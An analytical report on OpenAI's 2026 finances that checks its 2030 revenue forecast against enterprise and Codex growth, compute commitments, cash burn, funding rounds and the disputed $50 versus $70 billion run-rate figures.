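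OpenAI could therefore realistically reach $70 billion if agents do a lot of paid work, but it would be much harder if the company has to rely on fixed subscriptions. Usage charges, however, make workplace revenue behave more like API revenue, because a customer can use fewer tokens next month or move the work to a cheaper model without canceling anyone's seat.

### Business customers and Codex users

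The number of business customers has grown quickly. OpenAI had more than one million in November 2025. At its developer conference on 29 September 2026, it said that 2.5 million businesses used its products, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The two counts may not use the same definition, since a business can use a product without paying for it. Both also count a five-person shop the same as a bank, so they are a poor measure of spending by large customers.

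Codex's growth looks even faster, but OpenAI now counts Codex users together with those of ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and other office tasks that launched in July 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.6 million a week | Codex |
| 2 June | More than 5 million a week | Codex |
| 16 July | More than 9 million, period unclear | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
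| 29 September | More than 35 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Mid-October | More than 40 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The March figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the June figure from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) gives the latest count. The count for Codex alone roughly tripled between March and June. Its growth since then is unknown, because ChatGPT Work could account for most of the later increase.

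As the count climbed in July, OpenAI also reset customers' usage allowances several times and lifted a five-hour limit on the Plus, Business and Pro plans, according to 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). Extra use under a fixed subscription adds to OpenAI's costs before it adds to revenue. OpenAI didn't define an "active" user at the time, according to the same article.

Many of the 40 million are not business customers, since anyone with a free ChatGPT account can use Codex. According to Panto, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft, had more than 20 million users in mid-2025 and 4.7 million paying subscribers the following January. If the same share of Codex and ChatGPT Work users paid, the two products would have about nine million paying users, including individuals.

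The spread of Codex beyond programmers is more useful evidence for the forecast. In June, OpenAI reported that knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. They mostly used it for work such as reports and spreadsheets. Companies employ far more people who write reports than people who write software, so OpenAI needs this group to sell tens of millions of seats.

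### The doubling in the third quarter of 2026

OpenAI told Fortune that its annualized enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter of 2026, Forlini reported. Friar had said on 10 November that enterprise business doubled from the previous quarter, consumer sales rose 20%, and each now supplied half of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

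These figures fit OpenAI's total revenue. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), so businesses and consumers each paid about $5 billion. Working backward from Friar's growth rates gives second-quarter revenue of $2.5 billion from businesses and $4.2 billion from consumers, a total of $6.7 billion. Applying the 17% second-quarter growth reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) to first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion gives the same total.

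The sales pace at the end of the quarter had probably risen even more than the quarterly total. Mills's sources said in late September that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. Those sources also supplied the disputed $70 billion run rate, but Friar's figures make their claim about enterprise sales plausible.

The enterprise and consumer halves make up all of OpenAI's revenue, so the enterprise half must include the API and can be compared with the $118 billion forecast. If business revenue grew at a constant 97% a year from about $4 billion in 2025, it would reach only about $8 billion in 2026. OpenAI took in about $7.5 billion from businesses in the second and third quarters alone.

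Businesses also supplied 50% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 31% in 2025 and above the 42% that OpenAI forecast for 2030. Strong business sales could therefore make up for some of the shortfall in advertising.

Friar credited coding and cybersecurity products, and said that companies were starting to adopt assistants such as Dots, OpenAI's agent platform for businesses. 杨 reported that sales to small and medium-sized businesses grew more in that quarter than in the previous six combined. 孙, drawing on The Information, writes that demand for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's image models raised API sales. OpenAI had also moved resources from projects such as its video app to Codex, and was pursuing more large corporate contracts.

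All this happened in a quarter with several major product launches. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that growth rebounded from a slower period as demand for newer models and enterprise products picked up. If sales depend this much on each new model, OpenAI will have to keep releasing models that businesses prefer to its rivals'.

### Anthropic's lead and the pressure on prices

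Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and its revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter was more than three times OpenAI's business revenue. The gap is smaller on a like-for-like basis, because Anthropic's figure includes some consumer revenue and the full value of sales made through partners. OpenAI's business revenue was growing faster, at 100% compared with Anthropic's 47%, but Anthropic added more dollars from one quarter to the next, about $5.4 billion compared with OpenAI's $2.5 billion.

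*오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports the Wall Street Journal's view that Anthropic had moved ahead in coding and productivity tools and that OpenAI had spent most of 2026 trying to catch up. Friar attributed part of Anthropic's success to its sales through several cloud providers. 杨 reported that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had kept it from doing the same. Friar expected wider distribution to be a strong source of growth in 2027, though OpenAI's accounts may understate that growth if it books these sales net.

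Open-weight models put downward pressure on prices. Their developers publish the trained model, so a company can run it on its own or rented computers without paying the developer for each token. A business sorting thousands of routine emails may not need the best model, and will compare OpenAI's price with the cost of running an open one. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December 2026, according to Forlini.

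By September, OpenAI had cut prices sharply to win business customers from Anthropic and respond to these cheaper models, according to a Financial Times report cited by 鲍 (2026) in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. The cuts seem to have helped at first. Bloomberg's story in The Straits Times listed "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons OpenAI had regained momentum, and business revenue doubled despite them.

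On 30 September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a test of complex programming tasks, at about a fifth of the cost per task. Those are OpenAI's own results, relayed by 孙. If a customer switches from Astra to Sol and saves that much, it has to run about five times as many tasks for OpenAI to earn the same amount from it.

Competitors are cutting prices too. In July, hours after OpenAI announced that its agents had seven million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised the weekly limits on its coding tool by 50%. *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* interprets this as a response to Codex's growth. Lower prices and discounts held back Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Businesses may do much more with AI by 2030 but spend less on it than OpenAI expects.

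Independent data on the competition are scarce. Forlini cites OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account, for the claim that Google's new Neon model is gaining market share. OpenRouter's data cover only traffic through its own service, and its customers can switch models more easily than a company with a yearly contract can. The data are therefore a poor measure of business spending, though they are an early sign of which models developers prefer.

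### The pause in October and November

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Neither individuals nor businesses had reportedly increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected.

Businesses probably account for most of the shortfall. In October, OpenAI told investors that annualized revenue would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, and people familiar with the forecast said enterprise growth was driving most of the increase (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects a $70bn revenue run rate by year-end, Bloomberg reports*).

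The price cuts may also have contributed, although the sources don't mention them. Customers may have been doing more work with OpenAI's models while paying about the same in total. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on the last day of the third quarter, so its lower cost could only reduce revenue from October onward.

Run rate is especially uncertain for sales that depend on usage. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's run rate as current subscription revenue plus a year's usage projected from recent data. The projection can rise after a few busy weeks following a popular release, or fall after a few quiet ones.

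A two-month pause in the growth of business spending would do little damage to the 2030 forecast. If businesses supplied half of the $50 billion run rate at the end of September, they were spending $25 billion a year. That spending would have had to grow about 51% a year from then to reach $118 billion in 2030. After two flat months, it would have to grow about 54% a year. If it stayed flat until September 2027, it would have to grow about 76% a year from then on.

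## Checking the computing capacity and funding the forecast needs

OpenAI's higher revenue forecast depends on much higher spending. In February 2026 the company added $141 billion to its expected revenue for 2026 through 2030 and about $250 billion to its expected costs. The money it had raised by late 2026 would last until sometime in 2028, but it expected to keep spending more cash than it took in until 2030.

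### Why revenue depends on computing capacity

OpenAI needs computing capacity for every answer ChatGPT gives, whether or not the user pays. It also needs capacity to train new models, and it pays for that training before the models earn anything. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, when its revenue was $3.7 billion.

Friar wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". She compared annualized revenue with capacity in gigawatts, a measure of the electrical power that data centers draw. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts and $2 billion in annualized revenue in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, and about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion in 2025. The ratio was about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. According to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya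 cited the same ratio to Friar in a 2026 interview, and she did not dispute it.

At $10 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would need 20 gigawatts to earn $200 billion and about 28 gigawatts, roughly 15 times its 2025 capacity, to earn $282 billion. But revenue per gigawatt is only a rough guide. Revenue and capacity would rise together even if sales came first, because OpenAI spends its revenue on more capacity. Newer chips also do more work with the same power. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Over those two years, its computing power grew about 16-fold and its annualized revenue about 10-fold, so each unit of computing power was earning more than a third less.

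Advertising could reverse that decline, because OpenAI already pays to serve free users and would earn more from the same answers. Price cuts add to it. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026, Friar wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). Friar also reported that engineering work had made the company's models 20% cheaper to serve. If Luna's computing needs fell by that 20%, OpenAI would still earn 75% less from Luna for the same computing.

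OpenAI was short of computing capacity during 2026. In September an unnamed source told The New York Times that it still had far too little, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. The shortage supports the forecast because it suggests OpenAI could sell more if it had more computers, but it also means that money alone may not be enough to secure the capacity. Oracle has agreed to supply 6 gigawatts, but most of that is still in development. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said supply could meet only about 70% of demand. Broadcom, which is working on OpenAI's first custom chip, said land, power and data-center buildings would determine when capacity arrived. Oracle also plans to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares, so OpenAI depends on its suppliers' investors as well as its own.

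### Three spending figures

Reports about OpenAI's spending use three large figures that are easy to confuse.

| Amount | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Commitments to develop 30 gigawatts of capacity | Not specified |
| About $600 billion | Total spending on computing | Through 2030 |
| $665 billion | Costs of training and running models | Through 2030 |

Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure in 2025, and Fortune (2025) also tied it to 30 gigawatts. OpenAI executives estimated that each gigawatt cost around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. At that price, 30 gigawatts would cost $1.5 trillion, close to Altman's figure. Cloud and data-center companies pay much of the building cost upfront, and OpenAI pays them over the years it uses the capacity.

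The $600 billion compute spending figure became public alongside the $280 billion revenue forecast. CNBC reported it, as did Babu and Rooprai (2026), citing their own source, in *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says*. telecomlive's *OpenAI reduces spending plan by $800 billion* subtracted the figure from the $1.4 trillion and called the difference a cut.

OpenAI may have scaled back its plans, but subtracting one total from the other can't show by how much, because some of the contracts run past 2030. Tunguz estimated when OpenAI would pay for $1.15 trillion of contracts covering 2025 through 2035. For Oracle's $300 billion contract, he assumed payments of $25 billion in 2027, $60 billion a year from 2028 through 2031, and $35 billion in 2032. On that schedule, OpenAI would pay Oracle about $205 billion by the end of 2030 and the other $95 billion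 later.

The Information reported the $665 billion figure from OpenAI's financial forecasts. The Decoder reported that nearly $440 billion of it is for training, which leaves about $225 billion for running the models. No source explains why the total is $65 billion higher than CNBC's figure, but it may include costs other than computing, such as researchers' pay.

Two articles add to the confusion over the $665 billion, which is a total of forecast costs, not cash burn. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026) treats the $111 billion that OpenAI added to its cash burn forecast as an increase in that total. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a July report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-center commitments, which are signed contracts rather than forecast costs.

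OpenAI told investors in February that it was tying its spending more closely to expected revenue, according to telecomlive's summary of the CNBC report. Friar had already written that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals", meaning that it expands in stages as sales come in. This gives investors some protection, since OpenAI could spend less if sales disappointed. It does little to support the revenue forecast, because spending less would also leave OpenAI with less capacity to sell. OpenAI may also have little room to cut back, because the contracts it had signed by July were worth almost as much as it then planned to spend through 2030, although some run past that year.

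### How the cash forecast changed

The table shows OpenAI's cash flow in billions of dollars, as The Decoder reported it. Negative figures are cash burn. The last two rows are calculations, and the 2025 figure in the last column is the actual result.

| Year | Early 2025 forecast | September 2025 forecast | February 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
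| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| Net total, 2026 to 2030 | +14 | −69 | −179 |
| Cash needed from 2026 until the first positive year | 39 | 107 | 218 |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected its first year of positive cash flow to be 2029. That September it moved the date to 2030 and raised its expected cash burn through 2029 by about $80 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. In February 2026 it kept the 2030 date but raised its expected burn by another $111 billion, which matches the $110 billion difference between the net totals, allowing for rounding.

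Adding cash burn to revenue gives an estimate of total cash costs. For 2026 through 2030, these costs come to about $604 billion in the September forecast and $855 billion in the February one. OpenAI added about $1.80 of projected costs for every extra dollar of projected revenue. The estimate is rough because customers don't always pay in the year OpenAI books the sale.

The same method puts cash costs in the February forecast at about $55 billion in 2026, $119 billion in 2027, between $230 billion and $244 billion in 2029, depending on how OpenAI divided revenue between 2028 and 2029, and $243 billion in 2030. OpenAI was thus expecting revenue to grow by roughly $90 billion to $100 billion in 2030 while its costs hardly rose. If costs grew by about 20% instead, that year's $39 billion of positive cash flow would disappear.

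OpenAI could hold its costs steady if it stopped increasing its spending on training. So far, though, it has planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, slightly more than its forecast revenue for each year. If its rivals were still training larger models in 2030, OpenAI would find it hard to stop increasing its own spending.

### Inference costs and margins

Gross margin includes only the direct costs of serving customers, mainly inference for OpenAI, and the "adjusted" version leaves out certain items. Training isn't one of the direct costs, so a company can have a good gross margin and still lose a lot of money.

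OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%. Inference costs rose fourfold, while revenue rose about 3.5-fold. OpenAI kept $4.3 billion of its 2025 revenue after direct costs, compared with the $6.0 billion it would have kept at the target margin. In November 2025, Friar said that OpenAI had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to, Fortune reported. But with $4.3 billion to cover all its other costs, OpenAI could have broken even only by giving up most of its training, which would have greatly reduced its chance of reaching the 2030 forecast.

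Buying expensive capacity at short notice accounts for some of the missed target, and OpenAI may avoid that in future by planning further ahead. It expected margins of 52% to 67% in later years, having earlier aimed for 70% by 2029. If the 67% is for 2030, each percentage point is worth about $2.8 billion that year, and a margin of 53%, which is still within OpenAI's range, would eliminate the positive cash flow.

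### Higher spending since February

OpenAI raised its spending plans again in the summer of 2026. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a 25% increase in July, to $750 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that a presentation from that month put the total through 2030 at $856 billion. The two figures may differ in scope, because 鲍 and 张 describe the $750 billion as spending on cloud infrastructure, while the $856 billion covers computing and infrastructure generally.

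The presentation also showed negative free cash flow of $278 billion over five years. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for its investments, so a negative figure is roughly the same as cash burn. A May version had shown $305 billion, and 鲍 thinks stronger sales partly explain the change. The lower figure, which Stan calls an improvement, is better than May's but $99 billion worse than the net total in the February forecast. Even if it leaves out 2030 because cash flow is positive that year, it is $60 billion worse than the comparable February figure of $218 billion. By the time of the presentation, OpenAI had raised its 2030 revenue forecast to $350 billion, so expected revenue and cash burn had again risen together.

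### Whether the money is available

OpenAI ended 2025 with about $40 billion in cash and raised $122 billion in March 2026. Together these would cover the $82 billion it forecast in February that it would burn in 2026 and 2027, and leave $80 billion, slightly less than it expected to burn in 2028. 鲍 likewise reports that the money raised in March could run out as early as 2028.

Some of that $122 billion was conditional. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, but $35 billion reportedly depended on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most kinds of work. If the condition still applies and OpenAI doesn't meet it, its cash would last only until about mid-2028.

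Amazon and Nvidia, which agreed to invest $30 billion, also sell OpenAI much of its computing capacity. As part of the deal, OpenAI extended its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years. The contract gives OpenAI real capacity, but a supplier may invest partly to win the business. Amazon's investment is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in the revenue forecast than the same sum from an investor that sells nothing to OpenAI.

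The autumn round was much smaller. Investors sent OpenAI $11 billion on 6 November at an expected valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it could raise up to $9 billion more, according to Deutscher. The full $20 billion would cover about four months of the $57 billion that OpenAI had forecast it would burn in cash in 2027. At the expected valuation, it could raise the whole $57 billion by selling less than 5% of the company, if it found enough buyers.

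A share listing would give OpenAI access to many more investors. The company filed confidentially for one in June 2026 and planned to list that autumn, but now intends to list in 2027. The official reason for the delay was growing public concern about the risks of AI, but some investors told the Financial Times that there were also doubts about what valuation a loss-making company could get, 鲍 writes.

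OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, when it reached $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Those figures exclude the shares OpenAI gives its employees, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including them brings the third-quarter operating loss to about $13.5 billion.

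OpenAI didn't necessarily burn that much cash. In 2025 it lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), but burned only $8 billion. There is also some good news for the forecast in the quarterly figures, as revenue rose by almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, while costs before share-based pay rose by about 24%. If OpenAI kept up both rates, revenue would overtake those costs in about a year. But Forlini reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

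Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. This is encouraging for OpenAI because it shows that a company selling similar products can come close to breaking even at that size. But investors could also choose to fund Anthropic, which needs less of their money.

In 2025 Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments." OpenAI has since raised enough to pay for the first years of its plan, so Luria's doubt now applies mainly to 2028 and 2029, when HSBC's estimated $207 billion funding gap also becomes hard to dismiss.

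### What OpenAI gains and risks with a high forecast

A company raising money has a reason to forecast high revenue, because a higher valuation lets it raise the same amount of cash by selling a smaller stake. In February 2026 OpenAI also had to persuade investors to accept far more spending. If its 2030 revenue were the $200 billion it forecast in September and its costs were those it forecast in February, it would have burned about $43 billion that year instead of generating $39 billion in cash. Lower revenue would have meant lower costs too, but OpenAI would still have struggled to show investors positive cash flow in 2030 without raising its revenue forecast.

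But if a company misses its forecasts, investors can punish it by paying less for its shares or refusing to buy more. News in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion lower than previously reported added to talk of an AI bubble, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The higher figure may not have come from OpenAI, however. The penalty seems to have been mild, since four weeks later OpenAI received its $11 billion at a valuation slightly above the $1.2 trillion under discussion in September, though the investors may have agreed to the terms before the October reports.

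Companies also have much more reason to fear missing a near-term forecast than a distant one. Investors will not know OpenAI's 2030 revenue until early 2031, long after the funding rounds and probably the share listing. A company that wanted a high valuation but feared an early miss would be cautious about the next two years and optimistic about the final year of the forecast, which is consistent with OpenAI's February changes.

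But OpenAI could have reached the same figures in good faith. In Tunguz's schedule, Oracle's data centers don't reach full capacity until 2028, and a company that expected to be short of computing capacity until then would also forecast most of its extra sales for the years after.

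## Comparing the forecast with 2026 revenue and later forecasts

In early December 2026, OpenAI was on course for about $35 billion of revenue that year, $5 billion more than it had forecast in February. It had also raised its 2030 forecast to $350 billion, which required slightly faster growth after 2026 than the February forecast had. The 2026 result is a weak test of the February increase, because OpenAI raised its 2030 forecast by more than $80 billion that month but left its 2026 forecast unchanged.

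### Annualized revenue through the year

OpenAI's annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, and press reports put it at $25 billion at the end of February. By mid-August it was above $40 billion, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told staff that it rose more than 20% in July. A source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Landymore, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

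| Date | Annualized revenue, $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 21.4 | Sources of The Information |
| End of February 2026 | 25 | Press reports |
| End of June | about 29 | Calculated from Friar's 70% growth figure |
| Mid-August | more than 40 | Bloomberg's sources; includes some Microsoft sales |
| End of September | almost 50 | What OpenAI told investors |
| End of November | about 50 | The Wall Street Journal's sources |
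| End of December | 70 or more | OpenAI's expectation in October |

The June figure of about $29 billion is $50 billion divided by 1.7, since Friar's 70% growth figure covers the third quarter. OpenAI added about $4 billion of annualized revenue in the four months after February and about $21 billion in the next three months.

The Journal's source said the November figure was 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for, which implies a target of about $62.5 billion. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would reach almost exactly that amount at the end of November, so the missed target and the year-end expectation were probably parts of the same plan.

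To get back to $70 billion, OpenAI would have needed to grow 40% in December alone, about twice its growth in July. A spokesman told the Journal that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that cybersecurity offered new opportunities. But annualized advertising revenue was only about $3 billion after Cyber Monday, so doubling it would still leave OpenAI $17 billion short.

### The missed targets in spring

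In April The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year. According to Estrada, the newspaper also reported that Friar had warned colleagues that OpenAI might have trouble paying for future computing contracts. The Nasdaq 100 share index fell about 1.5% that day.

Altman and Friar dismissed the claims. On X, Rittenhouse Research objected that the newspaper had ignored the new GPT-5.5 model and an updated Codex. OpenAI's press account agreed, citing "breakout Codex growth" and business products "on every cloud". These were reasons to expect higher sales later in the year, but they didn't address whether OpenAI had met its targets in the first months.

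The quarterly results make the Journal's report believable. If revenue had grown steadily by nearly 4% a month, enough to reach $30 billion in 2026, OpenAI would have taken in about $6.3 billion in the first quarter and $7.0 billion in the second. It took in $5.7 billion and $6.7 billion, about $0.9 billion less over the half year. But OpenAI may have planned for most of the growth to come later, in which case it was not behind its forecast to investors. Managers also often set internal targets above the forecasts they give investors.

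OpenAI's sales growth slowed from about 11% a month during 2025, or 37% a quarter, to 17% in the second quarter of 2026. Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush said at the time that they "strongly disagree with the notion that growth is weakening", Estrada reported. They were wrong about the slowdown but right to expect strong demand, because revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter.

In May, there was good reason to doubt that OpenAI would reach even the $30 billion forecast for 2026, let alone the 2030 forecast. By the end of September, it had taken in $22.4 billion, about $1.2 billion more than the steady path to $30 billion required.

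### Where the $70 billion figure came from

It is disputed whether OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion or $70 billion in September. To reach $282 billion in 2030, revenue would need to grow about 59% a year from $50 billion, or about 45% a year from $70 billion.

Mills, who had reported the $70 billion figure, wrote about it again on 8 October. Sources now described it as an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue, because investors wanted a figure calculated by Anthropic's gross method.

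The difference between gross and net accounting is too small to explain the $20 billion gap between the $50 billion and $70 billion figures, unless OpenAI's partners were making very large sales that OpenAI didn't book. A Reuters analysis carried by KSL found that Anthropic pays partners about 16% of sales made through them, which were half of its revenue in 2025. Switching to net accounting would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, while going from $50 billion to $70 billion raises OpenAI's by 40%. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, they would have to sell $125 billion of its models a year for their share to reach $20 billion.

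The figures could add up if Microsoft and other partners were selling about $20 billion a year of OpenAI's models and passing almost none of that money to OpenAI. No source reports partner sales that large. Adding them to OpenAI's revenue would also go further than Anthropic does, because Anthropic keeps most of the money from the partner sales it counts.

The Information's account, in which one investor applied Friar's 70% to an older figure, doesn't depend on hidden sales. It may also be compatible with what Mills heard. An investor who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic could have started from the $40 billion reported in August because it included some of Microsoft's sales, and then added growth that OpenAI had already partly counted.

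OpenAI's role is harder to establish because Reuters' and CNN's sources disagreed about whether the figure came from the company. Hürriyet Daily News wrote that revenue was lower than investors "had been led to believe". According to Dina, The Information reported that OpenAI had not disputed the earlier figures.

Someone could also have repeated a forecast for December as a figure for September. OpenAI's forecast of at least $70 billion by the end of the year became public on 9 October, and Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, presented it as a response to the previous day's bad news. The mix-up could have happened if OpenAI had already given investors that forecast in September, but no source says that it did happen.

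OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, which is consistent with annualized revenue rising from $29 billion to $50 billion. If annualized revenue had instead grown 70% to reach $70 billion, it would have started the quarter at about $41 billion, and OpenAI would have taken in roughly $14 billion over the three months.

### Revenue lost in the new Microsoft agreement

Until about April 2026, OpenAI received a share of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models to customers of its cloud service, Azure. The two companies then updated their commercial agreement, and OpenAI stopped receiving that share. A source told The Information that the $40 billion figure for mid-August still included that share.

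This makes growth during 2026 look uneven for reasons unrelated to demand. First-quarter revenue probably includes Microsoft's payments and most second-quarter revenue doesn't, so OpenAI's other sales must have grown somewhat faster than 17% between the two quarters. Comparing the August figure with September's will underestimate growth for the same reason.

No source gives the size of the lost share, but it can be estimated in two ways. OpenAI's audited documents show that Microsoft paid it $303 million in 2025. If all of that came from Azure sales, and if the payments would have tripled in 2026, OpenAI lost about $700 million between April and December. The run rate gives a higher estimate. Growth of 20% in July would have brought annualized revenue to about $35 billion, and steady growth from there to $50 billion at the end of September would have brought it to about $38.5 billion in mid-August.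 The reported figure was at least $1.5 billion higher, an annualized difference that amounts to about $1.1 billion over nine months.

Both estimates are rough. Microsoft may have offset part of the share against the large sums OpenAI owed it, in which case the 2025 payments were smaller than the revenue. Bloomberg's "more than $40 billion" could mean $40.1 billion or $43 billion.

OpenAI made its February 2026 forecast before the agreement changed, so the $30 billion for 2026 presumably included a full year of Microsoft's payments. Adding back $1 billion would bring the comparable 2026 result to about $36 billion and raise the margin over the forecast from 17% to 20%.

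The effect on 2030 revenue could be positive or negative. Salis wrote that the February forecast included Azure sales in its API line, so OpenAI has to replace whatever revenue it expected from them. It may do so by selling through other cloud providers, which Friar expects to be an important source of growth in 2027. Reuters reported that OpenAI excludes sales through Amazon and Google from its revenue, which conflicts with Mills's description of net accounting. Mills's description is more likely to hold in future, because OpenAI would have to record as revenue any money these partners pass on to it.

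### Estimating each quarter

OpenAI's annualized figures can be checked against its annual revenue by estimating its revenue for each quarter. Each estimate below is the average of the annualized revenue at the start and end of the quarter, divided by four. The $26 billion figure for the end of March assumes steady growth between the February and June figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Annualized revenue at start and end, $ billion | Estimated revenue, $ billion | Reported revenue, $ billion |
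|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21.4 to 26 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Second | 26 to 29 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Third | 29 to 50 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Fourth | 50 throughout | 12.5 | – |
| Year | | about 35 | – |

The estimates are within 4% of the reported revenue in all three quarters. The first two are slightly high, although OpenAI's practice of annualizing four weeks of sales should have made them too low. Uneven growth within the quarters or a change in OpenAI's method could explain this.

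OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue can be 25% higher than its third-quarter revenue even if monthly sales haven't grown since September, because sales were much lower at the start of the third quarter. Annualized revenue was about $30 billion in July and about $50 billion in October.

By the beginning of December, OpenAI was telling investors to expect $35 billion for the year. It had taken in $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth. 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information, also gives a fourth-quarter figure of close to $13 billion. OpenAI would take in almost exactly that much if its sales stayed flat. Steady growth to an annualized $70 billion by the end of December would have produced about $15.7 billion in the fourth quarter and $38 billion for the year. OpenAI had apparently stopped counting on the $70 billion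 when it made the $35 billion forecast.

### Later forecasts for 2026, 2027 and 2030

On 18 September the Financial Times reported new forecasts from an OpenAI presentation. 鲍 puts the forecast revenue at $36 billion for 2026, $350 billion for 2030 and about $840 billion in total from 2026 to 2030. According to 金融界's summary, the presentation dates from July, so it predates most of the third-quarter growth.

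The Information's 1 December report, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), was mainly about spending but also contained revenue forecasts. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, gives these as $35 billion for 2026 and about $105 billion for 2027. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors the same forecast. In *Presse* (2026), the German news agency dpa-AFX described the $105 billion as something OpenAI was aiming for, but the reports in English call it a forecast.

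The table shows annual revenue in billions of dollars. The figures for 2027 through 2029 together are calculations.

| Period | February 2026 forecast | September 2026 forecast | Forecast reported on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| 2027 | about 62 | – | about 105 |
| 2027 through 2029 together | about 364 | about 454 | – |
| 2030 | about 282 | 350 | – |
| Five-year total | about 676 | about 840 | – |

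The December reports give no figure for 2030, so $350 billion remains the latest one known.

OpenAI's $35 billion forecast for 2026 is higher than February's $30 billion but $1 billion lower than the figure in the July presentation. 金融界 describes the $35 billion as an increase of about 16%, which is right if the starting figure is February's. The cut since July is small, but it came after a third quarter in which revenue had grown by almost half, so OpenAI must have lowered its expectations for the fourth quarter.

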